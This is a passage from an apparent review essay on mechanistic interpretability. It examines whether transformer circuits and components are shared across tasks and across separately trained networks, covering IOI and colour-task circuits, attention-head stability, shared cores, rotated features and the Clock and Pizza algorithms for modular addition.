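To measure how much this explains, the researchers deleted everything the head does except these last two steps. The two steps alone reproduced 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text. The IOI label now seems to come from the choice of task, because the copied name happens to be the right answer in IOI, while on most text suppressing a confident copy corrects a mistake.

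The new description also helps explain the older puzzle of why ablating the three main Name Movers does so little harm on IOI. If nothing is copying "Mary", the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering the score of the right answer. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the recovery to the two negative heads. A natural subtask should support this kind of prediction, in which a description based on general text accounts for behaviour in a narrow task.

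### From names to colours

The best-known test of reuse between whole circuits is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, from 2023. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared IOI with a task in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did badly on the colour task.

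In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer. In IOI, the repeated name is the wrong answer, so detecting it steers the mover heads' attention away from that name. In the colour task, the repeated word "pencil" leads to the right colour, and three "content gatherer" heads use the repetition to steer the mover heads towards that colour. These three heads replace the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head used in IOI.

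The two circuits contained 32 attention heads between them, and 25 of these (78 per cent) were in both. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. The overlap depends on the researchers' decision to count only the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage of the search.

GPT-2 medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right, though it always named one of the three colours listed. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When they forced these three heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent, and changing only the negative mover head to 78.1 per cent.

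The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than the effect on the mover heads, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress. As expected from the IOI circuit, changing the inhibition heads made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and roughly tripled the mover heads' contribution to the right answer. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore worked in a task where the model had not been using it properly.

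The choice of task weakens the case for general reuse. The researchers knew the colour task well and had noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. Preliminary work on less similar tasks had found almost no overlap. In a fuller comparison, only 3 of the 18 components in a circuit for completing date ranges were also in the IOI circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with the IOI circuit, but all four were mover heads, which the researchers had expected the model to reuse to copy out the capital.

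The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads that most directly affected the answer in each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Some of the important IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved like mover heads on the colour task, so the role may be more general than any particular head that performs it.

### Combining circuits

If subtasks are modular, combining the circuits for two tasks might produce a third ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in *Circuit Compositions* with a 58-million-parameter transformer trained on ten operations on strings of symbols. They used a mask-learning search to find a circuit for each operation, then ran each circuit on the other operations.

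| Operation | Result for A B C |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C |
| Echo | A B C C |
| Repeat | A B C A B C |
| Reverse | C B A |

The circuits for echo and repeat could also copy, and they contained most of the copy circuit, as we would expect if copying were a step in both. But circuits can appear to transfer only because two operations produce some of the same symbols. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on an operation that swaps the first and last symbols, but only 0.01 on the positions where copying and swapping give different results.

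Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do echo, but a circuit containing both did it with 78 per cent accuracy. Repeat may supply "A B C" and reverse the extra "C", since a reversed string begins with its last symbol. Alternatively, because the full model could already do echo, making the repeat circuit larger may have restored enough of the model for the ability to return. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these explanations, but adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would help to do so.

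Combining circuits could also make them less accurate. The reverse circuit reversed strings with 96 per cent accuracy, but combining it with the swap circuit lowered this to 45 per cent. Self-contained modules should interfere with each other less than that. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that combining circuits pushes the model's internal state towards some task it can already do, which worsens its performance on the original tasks.

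### Shared subtasks and shared machinery

Two tasks can use the same parts of a network because researchers designed the tasks similarly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a symbolic task and one in ordinary language used some of the same heads. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so according to the paper, the shared heads may handle that answer rather than the evidence behind it. Giving the two tasks different answer formats would help distinguish these possibilities.

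The parts may also be ones that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested this on five language models and six tasks, which included IOI, addition and school science questions. They measured how much worse it is for a task to lose its own circuit than to lose another task's:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

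For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the search method. For circuits made of single neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. However, removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not affect performance on IOI at all. With one search method, the head and MLP circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the method made more difference than the task in this comparison.

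The gap would also be small if removing either circuit left the model unable to do much of anything. But the parts that turned up in every circuit do look generic. Of the 17 in Llama-3.2-3B, fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse, including Merullo and colleagues', could not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the 25 heads shared by IOI and the colour task. This is because Merullo and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of that comparison, and the low overlap with the date-range task suggests that most of the shared heads are not needed for every task.

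Another common control is to remove random heads from the same layers. Xu (2026) used it in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* to show that small groups of induction heads matter more for induction than other heads in the same layers. This rules out that any heads in those layers would work equally well, but the chosen heads might still matter for every task.

A better control for the mover heads would include tasks that should not need them. If these heads perform a shared copying subtask, removing them should worsen performance on tasks whose answer has to come from the prompt, but not on equally difficult tasks whose answer does not. If the heads are general-purpose, removing them should worsen performance on both groups. Researchers would also have to change what the heads attend to and check that the copied answer changes in the same way in each task, as Merullo and colleagues did for colours,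 because a drop in performance alone would not show what the heads do.

### The same head in different tasks

A head can take part in two tasks but play a different role in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that reused heads may often produce different outputs for each task. Mohapatra and Bassett studied this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) by keeping the information in the prompt fixed and changing only the question.

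Each prompt lists three facts about which points in a diagram have arrows between them, then asks either whether one particular arrow is present or whether two are both present. In one experiment, the written question about fact 1 stayed the same, but an early internal state was edited to resemble the state that a question about fact 2 produces. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B then gave the answer to the question about fact 2 on every prompt where the two answers differed.

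The edit also changed what later heads responded to. The share of the response that came from fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points for two heads in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points for two in Qwen. Resetting any one of these heads to its original output undid less than 2 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer, so none of them produced that effect alone.

Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a component's role depends on the task. That is true if the role is "respond to fact 1". But the heads could have the same role in both tasks, such as carrying whichever fact the question is about. The narrower label fails when the question changes, but the experiment is compatible with the broader one.

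Some of their other results are harder to describe as a head playing one fixed role. They asked versions of the models with extra training on such diagrams whether two arrows were both present, and made exactly the same change to an earlier head's output each time. A later head's average squared response was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the fact in question could affect the answer. A head's contribution therefore depends partly on how the rest of the network uses its output.

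### Drawing the task more broadly or narrowly

Several of these disagreements depend on where a researcher draws the boundary of a task. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) treats continuing a series of numerals, number words or months as three tasks, and finds that head 9.1 of GPT-2 small acts as a successor head across them. Under this definition, the three tasks reuse the same head. A researcher who defined the task as "give the next item" would see one task with three kinds of input, and the same finding would be evidence of stability within that task.

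A search on narrow tasks can also hide components that the tasks share. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined language models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt, in tasks based on different relations between words. Each relation led to a different set of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common component that also worked on other types of relation, with smaller adjustments for each type.

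*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the boundary much wider still, around whole domains such as language and social reasoning. According to Mohapatra and Bassett's summary of its results, tasks in the same domain share more of the neurons they depend on than tasks in different domains do. A division at that level may be real, but it does not show what steps a model takes in any one task.

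A label that covers more tasks usually has to be more abstract. On IOI alone, "copies names" adequately describes a mover head. If the colour task is included, the label becomes "copies one of the options in the prompt", and if capital cities are added, it must also cover extracting a fact about a country. Each change lets the label cover more tasks but also makes it easier for a head to satisfy. "Moves information between positions" would fit every task, because it is true of every attention head.

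A broad label is useful only if it rules something out. The label "copies one of the options in the prompt" implies that mover heads should matter little when the answer is not in the prompt, as in completing a date range. The small overlap between the date and IOI circuits is consistent with this, although the date circuit includes one mover head from the colour task, which attended to the starting year. "Copy suppression" is a more precise label because it specifies which earlier token the head should attend to and which logit should fall.

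## Whether separately trained networks share the same parts

If Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis is right, networks trained on the same task from different seeds should learn much the same circuit. "The same" could mean several things. Both networks might have an attention head that attends to the repeated name. They might have no matching heads but both represent, somewhere in the residual stream, which name was repeated. Or they might share only the procedure and carry out its steps in unrelated places. Networks look more alike as the comparison moves from heads to internal activity to procedures, but the standard for similarity also becomes easier to meet.

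### Matching attention heads

Head 9.9 in one network has no reason to correspond to head 9.9 in another, because swapping two heads within a layer leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore have to find the matching heads first. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. For most configurations they trained 50 networks that differed only in their training seed. For the two versions of GPT-2 small they trained five. They matched heads as follows:

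1. Run two networks on the same 100 prompts and record how much each token attends to each earlier one in every head.
2. Compare a head in one network with every head in the same layer of the other, using the cosine similarity of their attention weights averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest similarity, and average it over all the other networks with that configuration.

A score of 1 means that every other network has a head in the same layer with the same attention pattern. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1 in the first layer, fell to 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again near the output. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches between layers raised the scores slightly, but the dip remained.

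The high scores may be weaker evidence of shared parts than they seem. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble other heads in their layer more than middle-layer heads do. If all eight heads in a layer attend to roughly the same tokens, each will have a good match in any other network, even if the two networks divide the work differently. A fairer measure would subtract from each head's score its similarity to a typical head in the other network's layer.

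Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop could come from the first token. It can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there, and that agreement makes up a smaller share of the score on longer prompts. Two heads that each attend to a single token at every position, and agree only at the first, would have a similarity of 1/5 on a 5-token prompt and 1/50 on a 50-token one.

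Attention patterns also don't show what a head does with the tokens it attends to, so this method could pair a Name Mover with a Negative Name Mover, which has the opposite effect. Comparing what the matched heads add to the residual stream would catch such mistakes.

How far two networks share their heads depends partly on routine training choices, even when the networks learn from the same data and perform about equally well. AdamW is a version of the standard training algorithm, Adam, that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay. Networks trained with AdamW had clearly more stable heads in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, yet they predicted text about as well as the others.

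Starting values can also affect which circuit a network learns and where it forms. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a network trained from one seed reached similar accuracy to the others on a bracket-matching task, but had its specialised attention in a different layer. For *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), researchers trained several thousand copies of a three-layer transformer, varying the initial strengths of two parts of the network. Three circuits could do the task, and the initial strengths affected which one the trained network used.

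Each network could still have its own definite division into heads, so none of this makes such a division relative to the explainer. But a researcher who has worked out one network's division can't assume that the next network has the same one.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more consistent across separately trained networks than the heads that write to it. They compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment, which checks whether prompts that are close together in one network's internal space are also close together in the other's. This measure ignores rotations and the measure for heads works differently, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Applying centred kernel alignment to the heads' outputs would show how much of the gap comes from the measure. Still, the result suggests that networks may hold similar information even when different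 heads supply it.

### Shared cores in three small networks

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for shared information directly. A core, in this work, is a small set of directions in a layer's activity on which a task depends. A direction can matter only if the activity varies along it and the output responds to that variation. Schiffman therefore combines two tables of numbers: *H*, the layer's activity on many inputs with the average subtracted, and *J*, the sensitivity of the outputs to each direction of activity. A standard decomposition of their product,

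*HJ*ᵀ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ,

ranks patterns of activity by both properties at once. The method converts the top few patterns back into directions, which form the core. If *h* is the layer's state and *P* keeps only the part of it inside the core, two ablations then test the result:

- **Sufficiency:** replace *h* with *Ph*, and check that the network still does the task.
- **Necessity:** replace *h* with *h* − *Ph*, and check that performance falls to about chance.

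Schiffman began with three one-layer transformers trained from different seeds on sequences of four tokens. Each token was followed by itself 75 per cent of the time and otherwise by the next token in a fixed cycle. These sequences are Markov chains, meaning that the next token depends only on the current one.

Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional state. The full networks predicted the next token correctly 74.8 per cent of the time, almost the best possible. The cores alone did equally well, and removing them reduced accuracy to between 24 and 26 per cent, about chance.

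The three cores lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with angles of 76 to 89 degrees between them. These angles alone are weak evidence of whether the cores differ, since two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. Schiffman then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one from each core, that correlate most strongly, and repeats this for the remaining directions. The correlations were close to 1, so the cores carried nearly the same information in different coordinates.

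To see how high such correlations could be without a shared mechanism, Schiffman trained twelve more networks and added two controls.

| Subspaces compared | First correlation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores of the three trained networks | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Cores of untrained networks | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Random subspaces | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

Random subspaces reach correlations of nearly 0.9, probably because almost any three directions carry some information about the current token. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore not strong evidence by itself. Only the third correlation clearly separates the trained cores from the controls.

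### Agreement that the task guarantees

Even the third correlation may reflect the task more than the networks. The best prediction in this chain depends only on the current token, so a network has to distinguish four cases. Four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, and the cores are three-dimensional. If each core records only the current token, some linear map will take the four points in one network exactly onto the four points in another, and all three correlations will be 1. Any network that solves the task could therefore pass this test, regardless of the steps it uses.

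Schiffman also fitted a linear rule, *z*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *Az*ₜ, that predicts a core's next state from its current one. The rule's eigenvalues describe how it stretches and rotates states, and they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. They closely matched the Markov chain's eigenvalues, and Schiffman suggests that the networks have learned the chain's dynamics. But here too, the next token comes from the data, so the fitted rule could simply describe which tokens follow which.

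Suppose the core only stores the current token's label in its own coordinates, as *z*ₜ = *Bx*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the label with the average subtracted. If the chain's average next label is *Mx*ₜ, then the best rule for the core is *A* = *BMB*⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as *M* for every invertible *B*. A core that only recorded the current token would therefore give Schiffman's result.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of this point in *All or None*. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final internal state with a vector for that token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, the parts of their final states that affect those probabilities differ only by an invertible linear map, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Some agreement between models therefore follows from their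 behaving alike.

The theorem covers only final states and exact matches in behaviour. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can give very similar probabilities and still have quite different representations, and that this happens in practice with image classifiers. Separately trained language models never behave identically, so a close match between their representations is not guaranteed and is therefore informative.

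Tasks can also determine more complicated internal structure. If the process that generates a text has hidden states, a good predictor needs to track how probable each state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities form a geometric shape that researchers can calculate from the process alone. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports finding this shape inside transformers, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that it also occurs in recurrent networks, which process text very differently. Both kinds of network have the shape because they model the same process, though they may calculate the probabilities in different ways.

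If every good predictor must track a certain variable, that fact about these networks doesn't depend on who is explaining them. But two networks can compute the same variable by different steps, so a shared variable is not evidence of shared subtasks.

Separately trained networks may look alike only because they give the same correct answers. One way to test this is to remove everything the task specifies before comparing them, which should make the similarity disappear if that explanation is right.

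### Shared cores in six language models

Schiffman applied a version of this control to six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In the first task, the model chose between singular and plural verbs after phrases like "The key next to the cabinets". The score was the probability that a model favoured plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so a model choosing at random would score 0.5.

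In every model, a single axis in one of the last layers had a large effect. Keeping only that axis gave scores of at least 0.91, and reversing it lowered them below 0.10. In the example about the key, reversing the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 51 to 1 per cent and raised that of "are" from 6 to 75 per cent.

Removing the axis gave scores between 0.10 and 0.24, well below chance. If the axis were the model's only record of grammatical number, the scores should have been near 0.5. The prompts paired each subject with another noun of the opposite number, such as "cabinets", so the model was probably making the verb agree with that other noun instead.

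The position of each prompt along the axis correlated between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. Some correlation is guaranteed, because any two models that get agreement right have to separate singular subjects from plural ones. But the correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number, so the same sentences also tended to give a stronger signal in different models.

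It is less clear whether this axis corresponds to a step in a procedure. It was in the last eighth of the layers in every model, and in the last layer of two, where it may only record the answer. It is at least a fairly general signal of grammatical number, because reversing it while a model generated text freely also changed verbs that Schiffman had not used to find it.

IOI is a better test because it seems to need several steps. Reversing a core at the final token could reverse the answer, but the models still did well without that core. Schiffman then extracted a pair of cores, one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the final token. The pair's combined size ranged from 16 dimensions in GPT-2 small to 143 in Gemma. On new names and sentences, reversing either core made the models choose the wrong name, and removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69.

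The two cores also seem to work together in similar ways in different models. For each model, Schiffman fitted a linear rule that predicts the final core's state from the state of the core at the repeated name. Schiffman then replaced the earlier core's state with the one from a matching prompt. Each model's own rule predicted 77 per cent of the resulting change in the final core, on average, while a rule carried over from another model predicted 60 per cent. Carrying a rule over required maps between the models' cores, but Schiffman fitted these on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. When Schiffman shuffled the prompts during the fit, the carried-over rule predicted almost none of the change.

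This is some of the best evidence for a shared division of labour, although part of the result follows from the design of the prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the name at the second mention, so in any network that does the task, the information that determines the answer has to enter there and reach the final token. The design doesn't guarantee that a small core will control the answer at each place, or that a rule fitted in one model will work in another.

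Some similarity also remained when Schiffman removed all the task variables and the choice of sentence template from the comparison of cores at the final token. The strongest correlation between models then averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled.

The boundary of the IOI cores still depends on the analyst. For agreement, the method ranked the first direction as at least 40 times as important as the second, so the cutoff was obvious. For IOI, successive directions mostly differed in strength by less than 10 per cent, and Schiffman had to choose how much a core must preserve or destroy. In Qwen, 51 dimensions were enough to do the task and reverse the answer, but it took 108 to meet the test of necessity as well.

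### Features that match after a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the bolder claim that networks trained from different seeds have the same features, but their residual streams are rotated relative to each other. The main evidence comes from nine versions of Pythia-70m. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary used in *CircuitSteer*, on one version and applied it to the others. From the third layer onwards, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average state.

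McCann then ran both networks on the same text and found the rotation *R* that brought their states closest together:

*R* = the rotation *O* that minimises ‖*A*₂*O* − *A*₁‖

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ contain the two networks' internal states. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's states.

This is a large improvement, but good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. McCann also studied a small bracket-matching transformer, where the autoencoder explained about 98 to 99 per cent of the variation in rotated states, but it also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in random noise with the same average and covariance as real activity. Most of the success could therefore come from similarity in how the two networks' activity is spread out.

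Comparing when each feature is active is a more demanding test. After the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one Pythia network and in another rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Even in the best layer, only about half of the features had a correlation above 0.5. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between seeds, but judging by these correlations, a good deal seems to remain unexplained.

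Another of McCann's findings is hard to fit with the theory. Before any rotation, at least 98 per cent of features in the intermediate layers had a counterpart pointing in a similar direction in the other network, with an average similarity above 0.9. Yet McCann also found that *R* looked completely random. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation should leave even the best matches with a similarity below about 0.2. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random values and their directions changed little during training, in which case we can't learn anything about the networks from the matches.

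The rotation also failed to match up the networks' parts, so similar internal states do not imply that the same heads and MLP blocks have the same functions. In the bracket-matching transformers, McCann aligned two networks as well as possible, then used the effects of ablating components in one to predict the effects in the other. The predictions correlated with the real effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 that McCann had set as the standard.

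Fitting a map between two networks always gives the explainer some freedom. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, and an arbitrary linear map has 262,144. Both can exaggerate a similarity, although they are less flexible than the non-linear maps that can align an algorithm with an untrained network.

Researchers face the same problem in model stitching, where they connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a fitted layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires this layer to be flexible enough to align the networks without adding computing capacity. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two ways to fit the layer. A layer trained on the task may learn to produce whatever states make the second network answer correctly, even states that network would never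 normally be in. This is less likely when the layer is fitted to the second network's own states.

Any fitted match needs to be tested on new text and compared with results from untrained networks, shuffled prompts and matched noise. Interventions give a stronger test. If two networks share a feature, the effect of changing it in one should predict the effect of the corresponding change in the other. McCann showed that steering directions from one Pythia network disrupt another when applied without a rotation. It would be more informative to rotate the directions first and see whether they then have the intended effect.

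### The same procedure with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared the procedures that circuits carry out, rather than heads or directions. They followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160m, heads changed roles while performance stayed steady. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. Late in training, another head took over from the main successor head.

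To find out whether the procedure changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps of the IOI circuit at the end of training, then measured the importance of each step at earlier checkpoints:

importance of a step = effect of ablating its heads / effect of ablating every head that could have the same influence

The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed function, and they were also high in the larger models. These results are consistent with a subtask belonging to the network's organisation rather than to any particular head.

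However, checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because each network develops from the one before. The models of different sizes also shared their training data and basic design. Tigges and colleagues scored only the steps they had already identified, so they could have missed a second procedure operating alongside those steps. Working out each circuit from scratch in models trained with different seeds, then repeating the measurements, would address most of these concerns.

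The procedures also differed slightly. Pythia-160m's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Copy-suppression heads, which make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small, helped the Pythia models. Both names already had high scores when these heads acted, and the heads lowered the repeated name's score more. A similar mechanism may allow head 10.7 of GPT-2 small to do IOI in isolation.

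GPT-2 small and Pythia both remove the repeated name, but Pythia does this partly by lowering the name's score directly, while GPT-2 small relies on directing attention away from it. Whether these count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes, which is Craver's point about types of mechanism.

Networks can look even more alike when described more broadly. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters from four seeds and measured how each prediction responded to small changes in each head's weights. When they mapped the responses, the same kinds of token, such as numbers and the ends of words, tended to appear in the same regions for all four networks. This regularity is real, but the networks all learned from the same kind of text, and the maps don't show which steps any of them takes.

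Tigges and colleagues caution that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms. Such tasks would also better test whether the same parts recur only because of the task. The test needs a task with several known procedures that give the same outputs but use different intermediate values, as the two procedures for XOR do. If networks trained from many seeds still learned the same procedure, the task alone could not explain it, though their shared design and training method might. Modular addition, which small networks can learn perfectly, is such a task.

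## Modular addition: one algorithm or several?

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The task is so small that researchers can test a network on every possible input. But they still disagree about whether trained networks use one algorithm or several, partly because they describe the networks at different levels of detail.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

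On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°. A network can represent each hour as the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the hour's angle, so 3 becomes (0, 1) and 5 becomes (−0.866, 0.5).

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, adds the two angles to get 240°, or 8. The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it has to rotate one point by the angle of the other. Rotating by *B* moves (1, 0) to (cos *B*, sin *B*) and (0, 1) to (−sin *B*, cos *B*). The point (cos *A*, sin *A*) therefore moves to

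cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 × (−0.866) − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

sin(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* sin *B* + sin *A* cos *B* = 0 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.866) = −0.866

This point is at 240°. The method depends on multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Let *m* be the midpoint of the two angles, (*A* + *B*)/2, and let *d* be half their difference, (*A* − *B*)/2. Then *A* = *m* + *d* and *B* = *m* − *d*. When we expand the cosines and sines, half of the terms cancel:

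cos *A* + cos *B* = 2 cos *d* cos *m*

sin *A* + sin *B* = 2 cos *d* sin *m*

The average is therefore cos *d* × (cos *m*, sin *m*). For 3 + 5, it lies at 120°, cos 30° = 0.866 from the centre. Doubling 120° gives 240°, which is 8. The average for 9 + 11, which also makes 8, lies in the opposite direction, at 300°, but doubling this gives 600°, the same angle as 240°.

A network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, because |cos *m*| − |sin *m*| is close to cos 2*m*, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° is close to sin 2*m*. For 3 + 5, this gives a point at about 243°, and the nearest hour is 8. Ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values but cannot directly multiply two inputs.

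Each algorithm then scores every possible answer *C*:

Clock logit = cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

Pizza logit = |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

The extra factor matters for 3 + 9. On the clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. The Pizza algorithm therefore gives every answer a logit of zero, while the Clock algorithm correctly gives 12.

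A network can use several circles at once, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times the hours go around the circle. On a second circle with the hours 60° apart, 3 and 9 are both at 180°. Reversing their average gives a point at 0°, which is the position of 12 on the original clock. The second circle gives the wrong answer for 3 + 3, but the original circle gives its strongest signal for that sum.

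### Telling Clock from Pizza in trained networks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. In one network they fixed the attention weights, so that attention could only add the inputs together. The other had ordinary attention, which can multiply. They compared the two in three ways:

- **Gradient symmetry:** the Pizza algorithm starts from an average, so a small change to either input has the same effect on the output. In the Clock algorithm, the effect depends on the other input. The similarity between the two effects was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.
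- **Distance irrelevance:** the right answer's logit depends on the gap between the inputs in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock algorithm. On a measure where lower values mean more dependence on the gap, the networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.
- **Isolated circles:** with only one circle left, the fixed-attention network was right 32.8 per cent of the time and failed completely at particular gaps. The accuracy of the ordinary network did not depend on the gap.

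For the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits from each isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The Clock figure is high because the formulas share a factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 81 per cent even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Networks looked like Pizza when attention was weak and like Clock when it was strong, and the change came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. The researchers suggested that some networks might use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. They concluded that small changes to a network's design could lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm.

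Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly represented the numbers on circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. The test for circles was strict, so some of the others may have come close, but the researchers also saw numbers arranged along lines and three-dimensional curves. They left these networks out of the main comparison.

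### The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They based it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a sum into smaller sums. To add 3 and 5 on a 12-hour clock:

1. Divide by 3 and keep the remainders. These are 0 and 2, so the answer has remainder 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
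2. Divide by 4 and keep the remainders. These are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, so the answer has remainder 0 and must be 4, 8 or 12.
3. Choose the only number in both lists, which is 8.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number. A circle on which consecutive hours are 120° apart puts 2, 5, 8 and 11 at the same point, so a neuron that depends only on this circle responds identically to all four.

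Most frequencies do not divide the clock so neatly, and on a clock with a prime number of hours none do. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, whose members are close together on a circle but not at the same point. For example, if consecutive hours of a 12-hour clock are placed 150° apart on a circle, 3 is at 90°, 8 at 120° and 1 at 150°. A neuron that responds most strongly at 120° responds almost as strongly to 3 and 1 as to 8, and more weakly to 6 and 10.

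Combining frequencies then identifies the answer. Suppose an hour's score on each circle is the cosine of its angle from the right answer. On the ordinary clock face, 8 scores 1, and 7 and 9 each score 0.866. Adding the scores from the 150° circle brings 8 to 2 and leaves every other hour at 1 or less.

McCracken and colleagues proved that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough. With *m* frequencies on a clock of *n* hours, the right answer beats every rival by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, if

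*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough when *n* is 59 hours, the margin is one tenth and the probability is 90 per cent. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the number that trained networks learned grew in roughly the same way. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs were an exception, as they learned every available frequency.

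Across many training settings, the researchers could replace the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy. When they trained networks on addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, networks of every design tended to favour the frequencies that produce them. The researchers had first hypothesised that networks would use exact cosets wherever these existed. But they often found only one such frequency in a network, alongside others that did not produce exact cosets, so they broadened their proposed algorithm to cover both kinds.

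### Re-examining the Clock network

McCracken and colleagues unified Clock and Pizza by describing them more broadly. In a follow-up, several of the same researchers looked for the Clock algorithm in the trained networks and did not find it.

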